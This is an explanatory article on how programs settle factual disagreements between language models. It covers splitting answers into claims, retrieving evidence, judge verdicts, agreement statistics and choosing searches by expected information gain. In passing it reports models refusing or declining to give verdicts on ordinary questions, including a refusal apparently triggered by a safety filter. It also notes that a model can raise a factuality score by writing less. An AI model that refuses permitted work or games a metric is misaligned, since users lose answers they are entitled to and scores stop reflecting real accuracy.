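# Settling factual disagreements between language models through retrieval and search

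## What a factual disagreement between models is and when it counts as settled

Many people now use large language models to look up facts, but two models often give different answers to the same question. If asked what year an expedition first reached the South Pole, one model might answer 1911 and another 1912. They can't both be right. Roald Amundsen's party arrived in December 1911 and Robert Falcon Scott's in January 1912, so the mistake is easy to make. A reader has no good way to choose between the models from their answers alone, but can find the correct year in a minute with a search engine.

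A program can also do that minute of work. It breaks the answers into *claims*, statements small enough to check one at a time. A *disputed claim* is one on which the models give incompatible answers. For each disputed claim, the program searches the web or a fixed collection of documents and fetches passages that may bear on it, a step called *retrieval*. It then sends the claim and an *evidence packet*, made up of a few of those passages, to a *judge*, which can be another language model or a person. The judge reads the packet and returns a *verdict*.

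Most schemes allow three verdicts: supported, refuted, and not enough information. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence. This fourth verdict covers claims on which sources contradict each other and claims that are true but misleading. One of the paper's invented examples is the claim that a politician "has never lost an election", when she has only ever run unopposed.

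The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" is hard to draw, and it depends on whether the missing evidence would have turned up if it existed. No one will find a document stating that the singer Shakira is not Canadian, but so much has been written about her, all of it pointing to Colombia, that Schlichtkrull and colleagues let their annotators mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted. They treated the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence differently. The annotators found no earlier one, but an old curfew could easily have left no trace online, so the right label was "not enough information."

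A verdict of "not enough information" describes the documents more than the claim. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects grew more obscure, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they found false stayed under 2%. Nearly all of the drop was matched by a rise in claims that the auditors could neither confirm nor refute.

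### Four kinds of disagreement

The South Pole example is a conflict of *incompatible values*, because the two answers are different years and at most one can be right. Search handles this kind of conflict best, since a document that gives the date supports one answer and counts against the other. Such conflicts are common even between models of similar quality. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and found that any two models scoring above 60% picked different options on 16% to 38% of the questions. Search could not settle all of these disagreements, because the test measures reasoning as well as knowledge.

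Sometimes the models agree about the world and differ only about the label. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact calls a statement "true" if it is accurate and leaves out nothing significant, and "mostly true" if it is accurate "but needs clarification or additional information". Two careful people can read the same page and disagree about whether the missing information is significant. A commenter in kostaj's Hacker News discussion, *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, pointed out an example from an early set of model verdicts. Given the claim that all almonds are grown in California, four models called it false and the fifth called it misleading. It's hard to believe that the fifth model disagreed about where almonds grow. The models were applying *different thresholds*, and more searching won't remove that difference, though a sharper definition of the labels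 might.

Some disagreements come from *different readings* of the question. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), a Pennsylvania State University press release, describes a claim that two human fact-checking organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, read differently. PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim mostly false. The claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", which drew verdicts from true to false from five recent models, is also ambiguous. "Illegal" might mean that no country's law lets one person own another, or that every country has a statute making slavery a crime. A search can answer either question once someone has chosen which one to ask.

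Dates cause the same problem. "Alice supports industrial subsidies" may be true this year but have been false ten years ago. A claim therefore needs a *reference time*, the date for which a judge should decide whether it is true or false. Human fact-checkers rate a statement on what was known when the speaker made it, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. Once two models use the same reference time, either the conflict disappears or they still give different answers, which a search can settle.

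The last kind is *one model declining to answer*. *The Future of Facts* (2026) includes a test on winning lottery numbers. For draws before 2010, all of Google's Gemini 3 models scored near zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused to answer and the others because they gave wrong numbers. A search can check the numbers a model gave and, if there's a record of the draw, supply the right ones. It can't establish whether the refusing model disagreed, because a refusal gives no competing answer.

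Models differ widely in how often they decline to give a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models, now well out of date, on 61,514 claims and allowed them to return no verdict. The smallest Llama model did so on 10% of the claims and GPT-4o on 43%. The models that declined often were not always the more accurate ones. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, but Mixtral 8x7B declined on 37% and was the least accurate. A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to the evidence. One recent model refused to judge whether a PlayStation 4 running a certain software version can be jailbroken, most likely because the question triggered a safety filter.

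### What "settled" means

A disputed claim counts as *settled* when cited evidence favours one answer and rules out its rivals. Support for one answer does not always rule out another. If one model names William Hewlett as a founder of Hewlett-Packard and another names David Packard, a search will find support for both, because the company had two founders and the answers never conflicted. If the models give different years for a first arrival, however, a good source for 1911 also rules out 1912. The evidence must be cited so that anyone who doubts the verdict can read the source.

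A disagreement can be settled without the answer being correct, because the judge's verdict is based on the evidence in the packet, and that evidence can be wrong. AVeriTeC's annotation process has the same limit. One annotator collected evidence on a claim and gave a verdict, then a second gave a verdict after seeing only the claim and that evidence, not the original fact-check. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the claim was discarded. This is a good test of whether the evidence leads to the verdict, but it doesn't test whether the sources are accurate.

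People also sometimes reach different verdicts from a search. When a second set of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, their verdicts matched the original ones on roughly seven in ten (a free-marginal kappa of 0.619 with four labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce). The reference answers that researchers use to grade automatic judges also contain errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and estimated that about 16% of the data was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change which models ranked highest.

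A majority vote among models also doesn't settle a disagreement, and evidence can settle a claim in favour of one model even when four others disagree. Voting is attractive because it requires no search, but it provides no sources to support the answer. Lenz Research, which has counted such votes on a large scale, warns that the majority is sometimes wrong and the lone dissenter sometimes right. Models can share a mistake, in which case a larger panel just repeats it.

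### Five models, each with its own search

Giving every model a search engine might settle some factual disagreements. If the models disagree only because they learned different things in training, reading the web should bring them into agreement. The best evidence on this comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz with data from July 2026.

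They took the 1,000 most recent eligible claims users had submitted to the platform, none older than 1 May 2026, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Lenz rewrote each claim in neutral, standard wording. Five models with web search then judged every claim: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Sonar Deep Research from Perplexity and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The prompt included the claim's submission date and short definitions of five verdicts: true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false and false. Each model had to choose one verdict and give a confidence score from 1 to 10.

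All five models returned usable verdicts on 997 claims. They were unanimous on 365 (37%). On the other 63%, either at least one model dissented from the majority or no verdict had a majority (112 claims). The size of a disagreement matters as much as its existence, so the study also measured how far apart the two most distant verdicts were on each claim.

| Widest gap between two verdicts | Example | Claims | Share |
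|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| One label | True and mostly true | 400 | 40% |
| Two labels | True and mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three labels | True and mostly false | 75 | 8% |
| Four labels | True and false | 34 | 3% |

The 63% figure may therefore overstate factual disagreement. Of the 632 claims without unanimity, 400 had verdicts only one label apart, and many of those could be further cases of the almond problem. On 23% of all claims, the verdicts were two or more labels apart, which is harder to attribute to taste, though Jordanov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-label gap may still come from a vague idea of what "mixed" means. Verdicts were directly opposed, true against false, on 3%.

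They also argue that 63% is a lower bound on error, because only one label can be the best fit, so at least one model is wrong whenever the models differ. This is too strong for claims on the line between "true" and "mostly true", which they concede exist, because either label may be fair. The argument is safest for the 109 claims with a gap of three or four labels, about 11% of the total.

To sum up the agreement in one number the study uses *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for agreement by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

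α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement actually observed between verdicts on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement that would arise if the same verdicts fell on the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0.

His smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each mark ten items 0 or 1. They match on six items, but 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, so they would match quite often by chance. D_o is 0.40 and D_e is about 0.44, so alpha is only 0.095.

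A version of alpha for ordered labels penalizes distant mismatches more than near ones. The Lenz panel scored 0.77 on it. By the usual convention, data with an alpha of 0.80 or more are reliable enough to draw firm conclusions from, while an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The five models' verdicts clearly depended on something in the claims, but replacing one model with another could change the verdicts.

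The ordered version measures the distance between two labels by counting the answers that lie between them, so a step between two popular labels is long. Nearly half of the 4,985 answers in the study were "true" and another fifth were "mostly true". With those counts, Krippendorff's formula makes the step from "true" to "mostly true" half the distance from "true" to "false". The formula squares distances, so a mismatch between those two neighbours counts a quarter as much as a flat contradiction. With evenly spaced labels, it would count a sixteenth as much. Some of the shortfall from 1 may well come from models differing on where "mostly true" ends and "true" begins.

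Part of the apparent factual disagreement between models comes from differences in how readily they use the middle of the scale. Gemini answered either "true" or "false" on 83% of the claims, Grok on 77% and Sonar on only 43%. Gemini and Grok, which used the extremes most, gave the same verdict on 76% of claims, more than any other pair. Gemini and Sonar agreed least often, on 49%.

Disagreement did concentrate in that middle. When at least three models chose "true", all five did 54% of the time. The figure was 51% for "false", but only 5% for "mostly true", 7% for "mixed" and 11% for "mostly false". The study offers two explanations but can't distinguish between them. Clear-cut claims may be easier to judge, or the models may disagree about where one label stops and the next starts.

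The models' confidence scores were of limited help in spotting disagreements. The models rated their confidence 9 or 10 on 76% of their answers. On the 451 claims where all five did so, their verdicts differed by two or more labels only 3% of the time, so unanimous high confidence was informative. A single model's confidence was much less informative because the models used the scale so differently (alpha for the confidence scores was 0.44).

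The study has limits. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, so a finding that no single model is enough suits its business, though it has published the claims, verdicts and code so that others can check the counts. The claims have no correct labels, so the figures measure disagreement, not accuracy. Each model judged each claim only once, and a second run would have changed some verdicts. Fable 5 failed to return a valid answer on 145 claims. Nearly all of those went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the study counted its verdicts as Fable's. They make up about one in seven of the verdicts attributed to Fable.

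The models also had no way to abstain. Jordanov and colleagues left the option out because they wanted to compare judgements, and in early testing some models had refused to judge claims that others always judged. A model with no relevant information therefore had to guess. For example, the five models gave five different verdicts on the claim that a little-known album exists only as MP3 files, with no lossless copy anywhere. If "not enough information" had been an option, several of them might have chosen it, and the apparent disagreement would have become agreement that they didn't know.

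Human fact-checkers appear far more consistent than models, but the figures aren't directly comparable. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had rated and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in rating. Such differences make up most of the Lenz total, so the 23% is a fairer comparison than the 63%, though it's still much larger than the human figure. Professional fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they sometimes rely on each other's work.

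The study had no group of models working without search, so it can't show whether search reduced disagreement, or by how much. The first edition, in May 2026, found dissent on 67% of claims, but it used other models, other claims and a four-label scale, and Lenz warns against comparing the two. The July data do show that giving each model its own search doesn't by itself produce agreement. Each model applied its own standard to the pages it found, and no judge compared the competing answers against one body of evidence. One claim in the set was that a published index of gender equality offers a downloadable dataset with a field labelled "required annual change", which anyone can settle by opening the file. The five models, all with access to the web, returned one "true", one "mixed", one "mostly false" and two "false".

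## Breaking conflicting answers into claims that can be checked

Each claim in the Lenz study was a single sentence, but models usually answer in paragraphs, and two paragraphs may agree on most points and conflict on one or two. To find the conflicts, a program breaks each answer into *atomic claims* and compares the two lists. An atomic claim states a single proposition that a judge can check without reading the rest of the answer.

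### From two biographies to a list of disputes

Take a constructed example, with an imaginary engineer and an imaginary bridge. Model A gives this short biography:

> Marta Lindqvist was an engineer, born in Gothenburg in 1902. She graduated in 1926 and designed the elegant Norra Bridge. Construction ended in 1938, and it was the longest bridge in the county until 1951.

Model B's version is different:

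> Lindqvist, born in Gothenburg in 1904, was one of the most underrated engineers of her time. She designed the Norra Bridge, which opened in 1939 and was the longest in the county until 1956. She later taught in Stockholm.

The program first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone. "She" and "Lindqvist" become "Marta Lindqvist", "it" becomes "the Norra Bridge", and "the county" becomes "the county where the Norra Bridge stands". Rewriting seems to work best as a separate step. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared claims written by models with claims written by people. The models did worse when they filled in the context while splitting a sentence into claims than when they rewrote the sentence first.

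Sometimes it's unclear what a phrase refers to. For example, a sentence about AI's role in advances in renewable energy and farming at two companies could mean that both advances happened at both companies or that one happened at each. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that prompts a language model to judge whether readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the context. If they wouldn't, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence. A program that compares live models can instead prompt the model to clarify the sentence.

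Next the program removes words that no source could confirm or refute, such as "elegant" and "most underrated". It shouldn't discard the whole sentence, because model B's praise also contains the checkable claim that Lindqvist was an engineer. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) include a rule for facts contained in opinions. They also treat a reported opinion as a fact about who holds it. Given the claim that critics found a film thrilling, a judge can check whether critics praised it, but not whether they were right.

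The program then splits what remains into separate claims. "Born in Gothenburg in 1904" becomes one claim about a place and another about a year, because a source could confirm one and contradict the other. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) also splits a sentence at "and" when the two halves could receive different verdicts, but it keeps dates, quantities and negations with the claims they qualify. For example, "until 1951" has to stay with "the longest bridge in the county" because removing the date would change the claim's meaning.

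Most extraction methods stop here because they check one text against outside sources. To compare two answers, the program also has to match their claims. Two claims match when they answer the same question about the same subject. The program can then check whether the claims are compatible.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Lindqvist an engineer? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
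| Where was she born? | Gothenburg | Gothenburg | Agreed |
| When was she born? | 1902 | 1904 | Disputed |
| When did she graduate? | 1926 | No answer | One answer only |
| Did she design the Norra Bridge? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| When did construction end? | 1938 | No answer | One answer only |
| When did the bridge open? | No answer | 1939 | One answer only |
| Until when was it the longest in its county? | 1951 | 1956 | Disputed |
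| Did she later teach in Stockholm? | No answer | Yes | One answer only |

Only two of the nine points are in dispute. The dates 1938 and 1939 may both be right, because a bridge can open the year after construction ends. A program that treated them as dates for the same event would ask the judge to choose between them. If the graduation year matters, the program can ask model B for it. The agreed claims could still be wrong, but comparing the answers can't reveal that.

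### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

This way of splitting text became common after 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues, in *FActScore* (2023), set out to measure how much of a model-written biography was true. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it didn't. Min and colleagues therefore used the *atomic fact*, a short sentence with one piece of information. An early OpenAI model proposed the split, people corrected it, and other people checked each fact against English Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that have support:

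FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts in the answer

A model's score is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. On biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity's model, which could search the web, scored 71%. The measure counts every fact equally and ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. It also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, which is mostly true for biographies.

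Many answers contain advice, comparisons and imagined examples, and a program that treats every phrase as a fact will produce claims nobody can check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports this fault in SAFE, which adapted FActScore's instructions for other subjects. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. It also split praise of Longwood House as a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place.

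The VeriScore method extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each describes one event or state, with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. To replace pronouns during extraction, the model reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after. The number of claims varies greatly with the kind of text. VeriScore extracted about 3 claims per 100 sentences of fiction, but 231 per 100 sentences when models continued passages from recent non-fiction books.

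Three raters compared lists of claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the test suited VeriScore. Song and colleagues asked the raters to prefer the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. They also left out SAFE's last step, which removes irrelevant claims, to save time and money.

A strict extractor can miss facts. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, including VeriScore and Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. About 99% of the claims from both VeriScore and Claimify followed from the text, compared with 89% for the weakest extractor. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable details in the sentences tested, while Claimify's covered 88%. The comparison comes from Claimify's developers, and GPT-4o did the extraction and most of the grading. When the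 developers reviewed a sample by hand, they agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's coverage labels. Missing a detail is a serious fault when settling disagreements, because if the extractor skips the detail on which two answers conflict, the program never searches for it.

### Comparing an answer with other models' answers

A program can also look for conflicts without splitting sentences. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services that is "zero-knowledge" in that it consults no outside source. It rewords the user's question in several ways, sends the versions to several models and collects sample answers, ten in the standard setup. It then divides the answer under test into blocks of about a sentence each, and a judge model compares every block with every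 sample.

If the sample supports the block, the pair scores 0. If the sample contradicts it, the pair scores 1, and if the sample has too little information, the pair scores 0.5. The block's score is a weighted average:

score(b) = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j

where s_j is the block's score against sample j and w_j is how much weight that sample gets. A threshold, τ, turns the score into a label. A block is accurate if it scores τ or less, contradicted if it scores 1 − τ or more, and neutral in between. One contradicted block is enough for the system to label the whole answer non-factual.

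Suppose ten samples have equal weight, six contradict a block, one supports it and three don't mention the matter. The score is (6 + 0 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.75, so with τ set at 0.3 the block counts as contradicted. The score is 0.5 if no sample mentions the matter, but also if five samples support the block and five contradict it, so the average can't distinguish a claim that appears in only one answer from one on which the models are evenly divided. A program meant to find disputes should keep the three counts separate.

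In one example, the system's score flagged a sentence from a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The sentence gave his year and place of birth, the university that awarded his doctorate, and the year of the award. The only error was the university, given as Berkeley instead of Brandeis. The judge then identified the mistake in a short summary. If the sentence had been split into atomic claims, the university would have been a separate claim from the start.

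Goel and colleagues tested FINCH-ZK on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had labelled the errors. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that contain errors) with recall (the share of faulty items that are flagged). FINCH-ZK scored 65.1 on whole answers and 49.2 on sentences, against 62.0 and 46.8 for SelfCheckGPT, which samples from a single model. When FINCH-ZK flagged an answer, it was right 84% of the time, but it missed nearly half of the faulty answers. A GPT-4 judge with retrieved documents scored 56.9 on whole answers. The judge's score comes from a 2023 study with a much older model, so it doesn't show that comparing models works better than looking things up.

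Judging each answer as a whole instead of in small pieces lowered answer-level F1 from 65.1 to 46.5, and the system found only 32% of the faulty answers. Taking all the samples from one model lowered F1 only to 62.0. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, F1 rose to 76.3. FINCH-ZK cites no sources, so it can find a disagreement, but settling it still takes a search.

### When separate claims mislead

Checking claims one at a time can miss errors that arise when true claims are combined. Chiang and Lee (2024) give an example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed. The model had combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football. The biography's FActScore is still 100%, because Wikipedia supports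 each claim separately.

To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, they gave the models five Wikipedia passages, which might describe different people, and asked for a biography. Their modified scoring method, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks the group's claims against that page alone.

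Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. Llama 2 13B's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, Tulu 2 13B's from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. The new scoring put Llama below Tulu, reversing their order. All three models are old, and Chiang and Lee chose the names because they were ambiguous, so the figures don't show how often current models merge people in ordinary use. But a judge that checks each claim separately will miss merged people whenever they occur.

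Shared names can also create false disputes. If one model describes the swimmer and another the football man, their dates will conflict even though both answers are correct. The program should check that both answers are about the same person before it matches their claims, and keep a detail such as "the swimmer" in every claim. Models can do much of the work of grouping claims by person. In Chiang and Lee's automatic version, GPT-3.5 came within 0.1 of the human annotators' average count of people per biography. The automatic version still scored Llama's biographies eight points higher than the annotators did.

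Claims can also lose a condition that affects whether they are true. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the judge would reject a claim that was not in the original sentence. In the Lindqvist example, a dropped condition would hide a real dispute. If both bridge claims became "the Norra Bridge was the longest in its county", the program would mark them as agreed and not check the dates.

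Metropolitansky and Larson tested how often context changes a verdict. They rewrote extracted claims with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the results. For the four extractors, 11.5% to 13.5% of claims got a different verdict from their fuller versions. In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter version didn't support the fuller one. For example, a page about a building architect named Miller might seem to confirm that "Miller has been described as an architect", when the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

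Adding context to a claim can make it a worse search query. In 5% to 7% of cases, searching with the short version of a claim found evidence that supported both the short and long versions, while searching with the long version found no support. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) recommend in *Molecular Facts* that a claim contain enough context to stand alone and as little extra as possible.

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the connection between two facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other, and a program that checks only the two facts will miss the error. When two answers give different causes for the same event, the causal link has to be a separate claim.

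Some claims are too small to matter to the question. Claims like "3.2 is a number" do little harm when a program compares answers, since models nearly always agree on them. Small disputes are more of a nuisance, because the program may waste a search on Lindqvist's birth year when the user only wanted to know who designed the Norra Bridge. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses one filter to remove irrelevant facts and another to remove repeated ones. However, Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check also removed claims worth checking. It is probably safer to match the claims first and then filter only the disputed ones, by asking whether a different answer would change the reply to the user, since the filter then has fewer claims to get wrong.

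### How finely to split

The main argument for fine splitting is that judges accept compound claims too easily. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the paper's system sometimes left a claim with several parts unsplit, then accepted the whole claim on evidence for only some of them. This is a particular danger in a dispute. A judge given a page that states Lindqvist's birthplace but not her birth year might accept both "born in Gothenburg in 1902" and "born in Gothenburg in 1904". The paper's method trains the splitter to suit the judge, and *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that it raises F1, averaged across the labels, by up to 6.24 points.

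One argument against splitting answers into claims is that it adds errors. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined texts that a judge had assessed correctly when whole but incorrectly after they were split. Some claims had lost context, some had become vague, and others repeated each other or changed the original meaning. FActScore's splitter produced more fragments and repetition, while VeriScore's more often left out context.

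The effect of splitting answers into claims depended on the judge. On short claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the F1 of AlignScore, a weak judge, from 41 to 43, but lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck from 72 to 60. On longer ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's F1 rose from 48 to 68, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 72 to 54. Even MiniCheck's large gain is doubtful, because its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts, stayed at about 57%.

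Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between easier claims and extra chances of error. They express the expected accuracy in two formulas:

Whole text: A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Split text: A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Here A is the judge's accuracy, which falls as a text becomes more complex. The original text has complexity k_o, and the pieces have a lower complexity, k_d. e_r is the chance that one search misleads the judge, and E_r is the total chance over all the searches. E_d is the chance that splitting the text causes an error.

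Splitting an answer into claims can help a weak judge but hurt a strong one, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge searches once for the whole text, or once for each of three claims after splitting. Each search independently misleads the judge 5% of the time, and splitting goes wrong 5% of the time. Without these errors, a strong judge would be 80% accurate on the whole text and 90% accurate on the three claims. With them, splitting lowers its accuracy from 76% to about 73%. A weak judge that would improve from 60% to 85% without these errors still improves with them, from 57% to about 69%.

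Hu and colleagues tested this idea by joining single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine claims each, then having GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. The table gives F1 scores for three text lengths.

| Claims in the text | Left whole | Best result | Split into nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 (left whole) | 85 |
| 4 | 81 | 84 (four parts) | 73 |
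| 9 | 62 | 73 (six parts) | 62 |

Splitting a single claim only made things worse. Longer texts benefited up to a point, and then the gain disappeared.

In these experiments, Hu and colleagues combined the verdicts on the parts into one verdict for the whole text, so a mistake on one part could make the overall verdict wrong. A program that settles a dispute between two answers doesn't need a combined verdict. If the judge gets Lindqvist's birth year wrong, it can still be right about the bridge. The accumulated search error in the formula therefore matters much less here, though a vague or distorted claim can still lead to a wrong verdict.

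*MiniCheck* (2024) has the same limitation, since it accepted a claim only if the document supported every part. It found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, while checking the parts took two to four times as much time and money. The claims were already short, typically with two to four facts each.

Later work suggests that the evidence matters as much as the size of the claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used real-world claims for which people had collected evidence on each part separately. Splitting claims helped when the judge had the right evidence for each part and reliable verdicts on the parts. With only general evidence or unreliable verdicts, splitting could make no difference or make the results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judges do best when claims are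 not split as far as possible, and trained a small model to choose how far to split them for a given judge.

A program can also split a claim into pieces and still consider the full claim when judging. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested a second check in which the judge sees each small fact alongside the full claim. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) judges the full claim and uses the pieces only to help find evidence and reach a verdict. One of its examples is a claim that a company bought two startups "as part of its expansion into healthcare". The company could have bought them for a different reason, and a judge that reads the full claim can catch that error.

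Recent splitters may also make fewer serious mistakes than the ones Hu and colleagues studied, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims its splitter made from them. Eleven segments had problems. Five claims had drifted slightly in meaning, three segments needed more splitting, two contained an unclear reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these problems changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. This is a single review in one field, but it is consistent with an earlier result. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and repair the errors in FActScore's splits, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on the ChatGPT answers rose from 54 to 71, close to its score on the unsplit text.

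There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences and arrived at different numbers of claims for 66 of them. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that even "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" could yield the further claim that California exists. A program comparing two answers can stop splitting once each claim contains at most one point of conflict. If both models answer that California and New York banned plastic bags, the program can leave the claim whole. If one names California and New York and the other names California and Oregon, it should separate the states and search for New York and Oregon. These two answers conflict only if the models meant their lists to be complete.

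## Searching for evidence that separates the competing answers

The two biographies of Marta Lindqvist disagree on her birth year (1902 or 1904) and on the year the Norra Bridge lost its county record (1951 or 1956). A program that verifies a single claim searches for pages about it and checks whether they support it. With a disputed claim, the program already has the rival answers before it searches, so it can look for a page whose content would differ depending on which answer is right.

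Many relevant pages don't help decide between the competing answers. A museum page that describes Lindqvist as an engineer from Gothenburg is about the right person, but it would read the same whether she was born in 1902 or 1904. Putting one of the answers into the query can also mislead. A search for "reached the South Pole 1912" returns accurate pages about Scott, who reached it that year, but those pages would exist whether or not anyone had got there before him. A search for the date of the first arrival is better, because a page that gives that date supports one answer over the other.

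Sometimes the best query mentions neither answer. To settle the bridge dispute, the program could search for a list of the county's bridges with their lengths and opening dates. If a longer bridge opened in 1951, the answer 1956 is wrong, even if no web page mentions the Norra Bridge's record.

### How much a search is likely to reveal

Statisticians have a measure for comparing possible searches, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply it to language models that gather information by asking questions. The measure is called *expected information gain*:

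EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y[ H[p(θ | y; x)] ]

Here θ is the correct answer, x is a search and y is what the search finds. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. The first term is the uncertainty before the search, and the second is the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

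Suppose 1902 and 1904 are equally likely at first, so the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. A biographical dictionary gives the right date nine times in ten and the rival date otherwise. Whichever year the program finds there, the probability of that year rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the search is worth about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The museum page leaves both probabilities at 0.5 and is worth nothing.

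The expected gain from a search depends on whether the source covers the question, how reliable it is, and whether it is independent of sources already checked. If the dictionary in the example has only an even chance of including Lindqvist, the expected gain halves to 0.27 bits. If it gives the right date only six times in ten, the gain drops to 0.03 bits. A second dictionary, consulted after the first, adds only 0.21 bits if it is equally reliable and independent, and none if it copied its entry from the first.

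The same quantity also equals the uncertainty about what the search will find minus the uncertainty that would remain if the correct answer were known. This is why a search with an unpredictable result can still be useless. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with the game 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a person from yes-or-no answers. In their example, asking whether the person is European is expected to yield 0.80 bits of information, because the answer is hard to predict but nearly certain once the player knows who the person is. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is expected to yield only 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost as hard to predict but knowing who the person is hardly helps. Searching an online forum where people guess at Lindqvist's birth year is like asking the second question, since either year might turn up there regardless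 of the truth.

Choudhury and colleagues' program prompts a model for a list of possible answers and a list of possible questions, estimates the gain from each question, asks the best one and then removes any answers that conflict with the reply. The last step was necessary because even GPT-4o kept suggesting people whom earlier replies had ruled out. On 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to choose its own questions. They note that the questions could also be web searches, but they tested the method on 20 Questions and film preferences.

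Calculating the expected gain seems to produce better choices than prompting a model to choose. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), where the task was to choose biology experiments, policies that used this calculation extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that was only prompted. The reliability of a web page is rarely known in advance, so a search program's estimates would be much rougher than those in the study, but they could still distinguish a biographical dictionary from a museum page that gives no dates.

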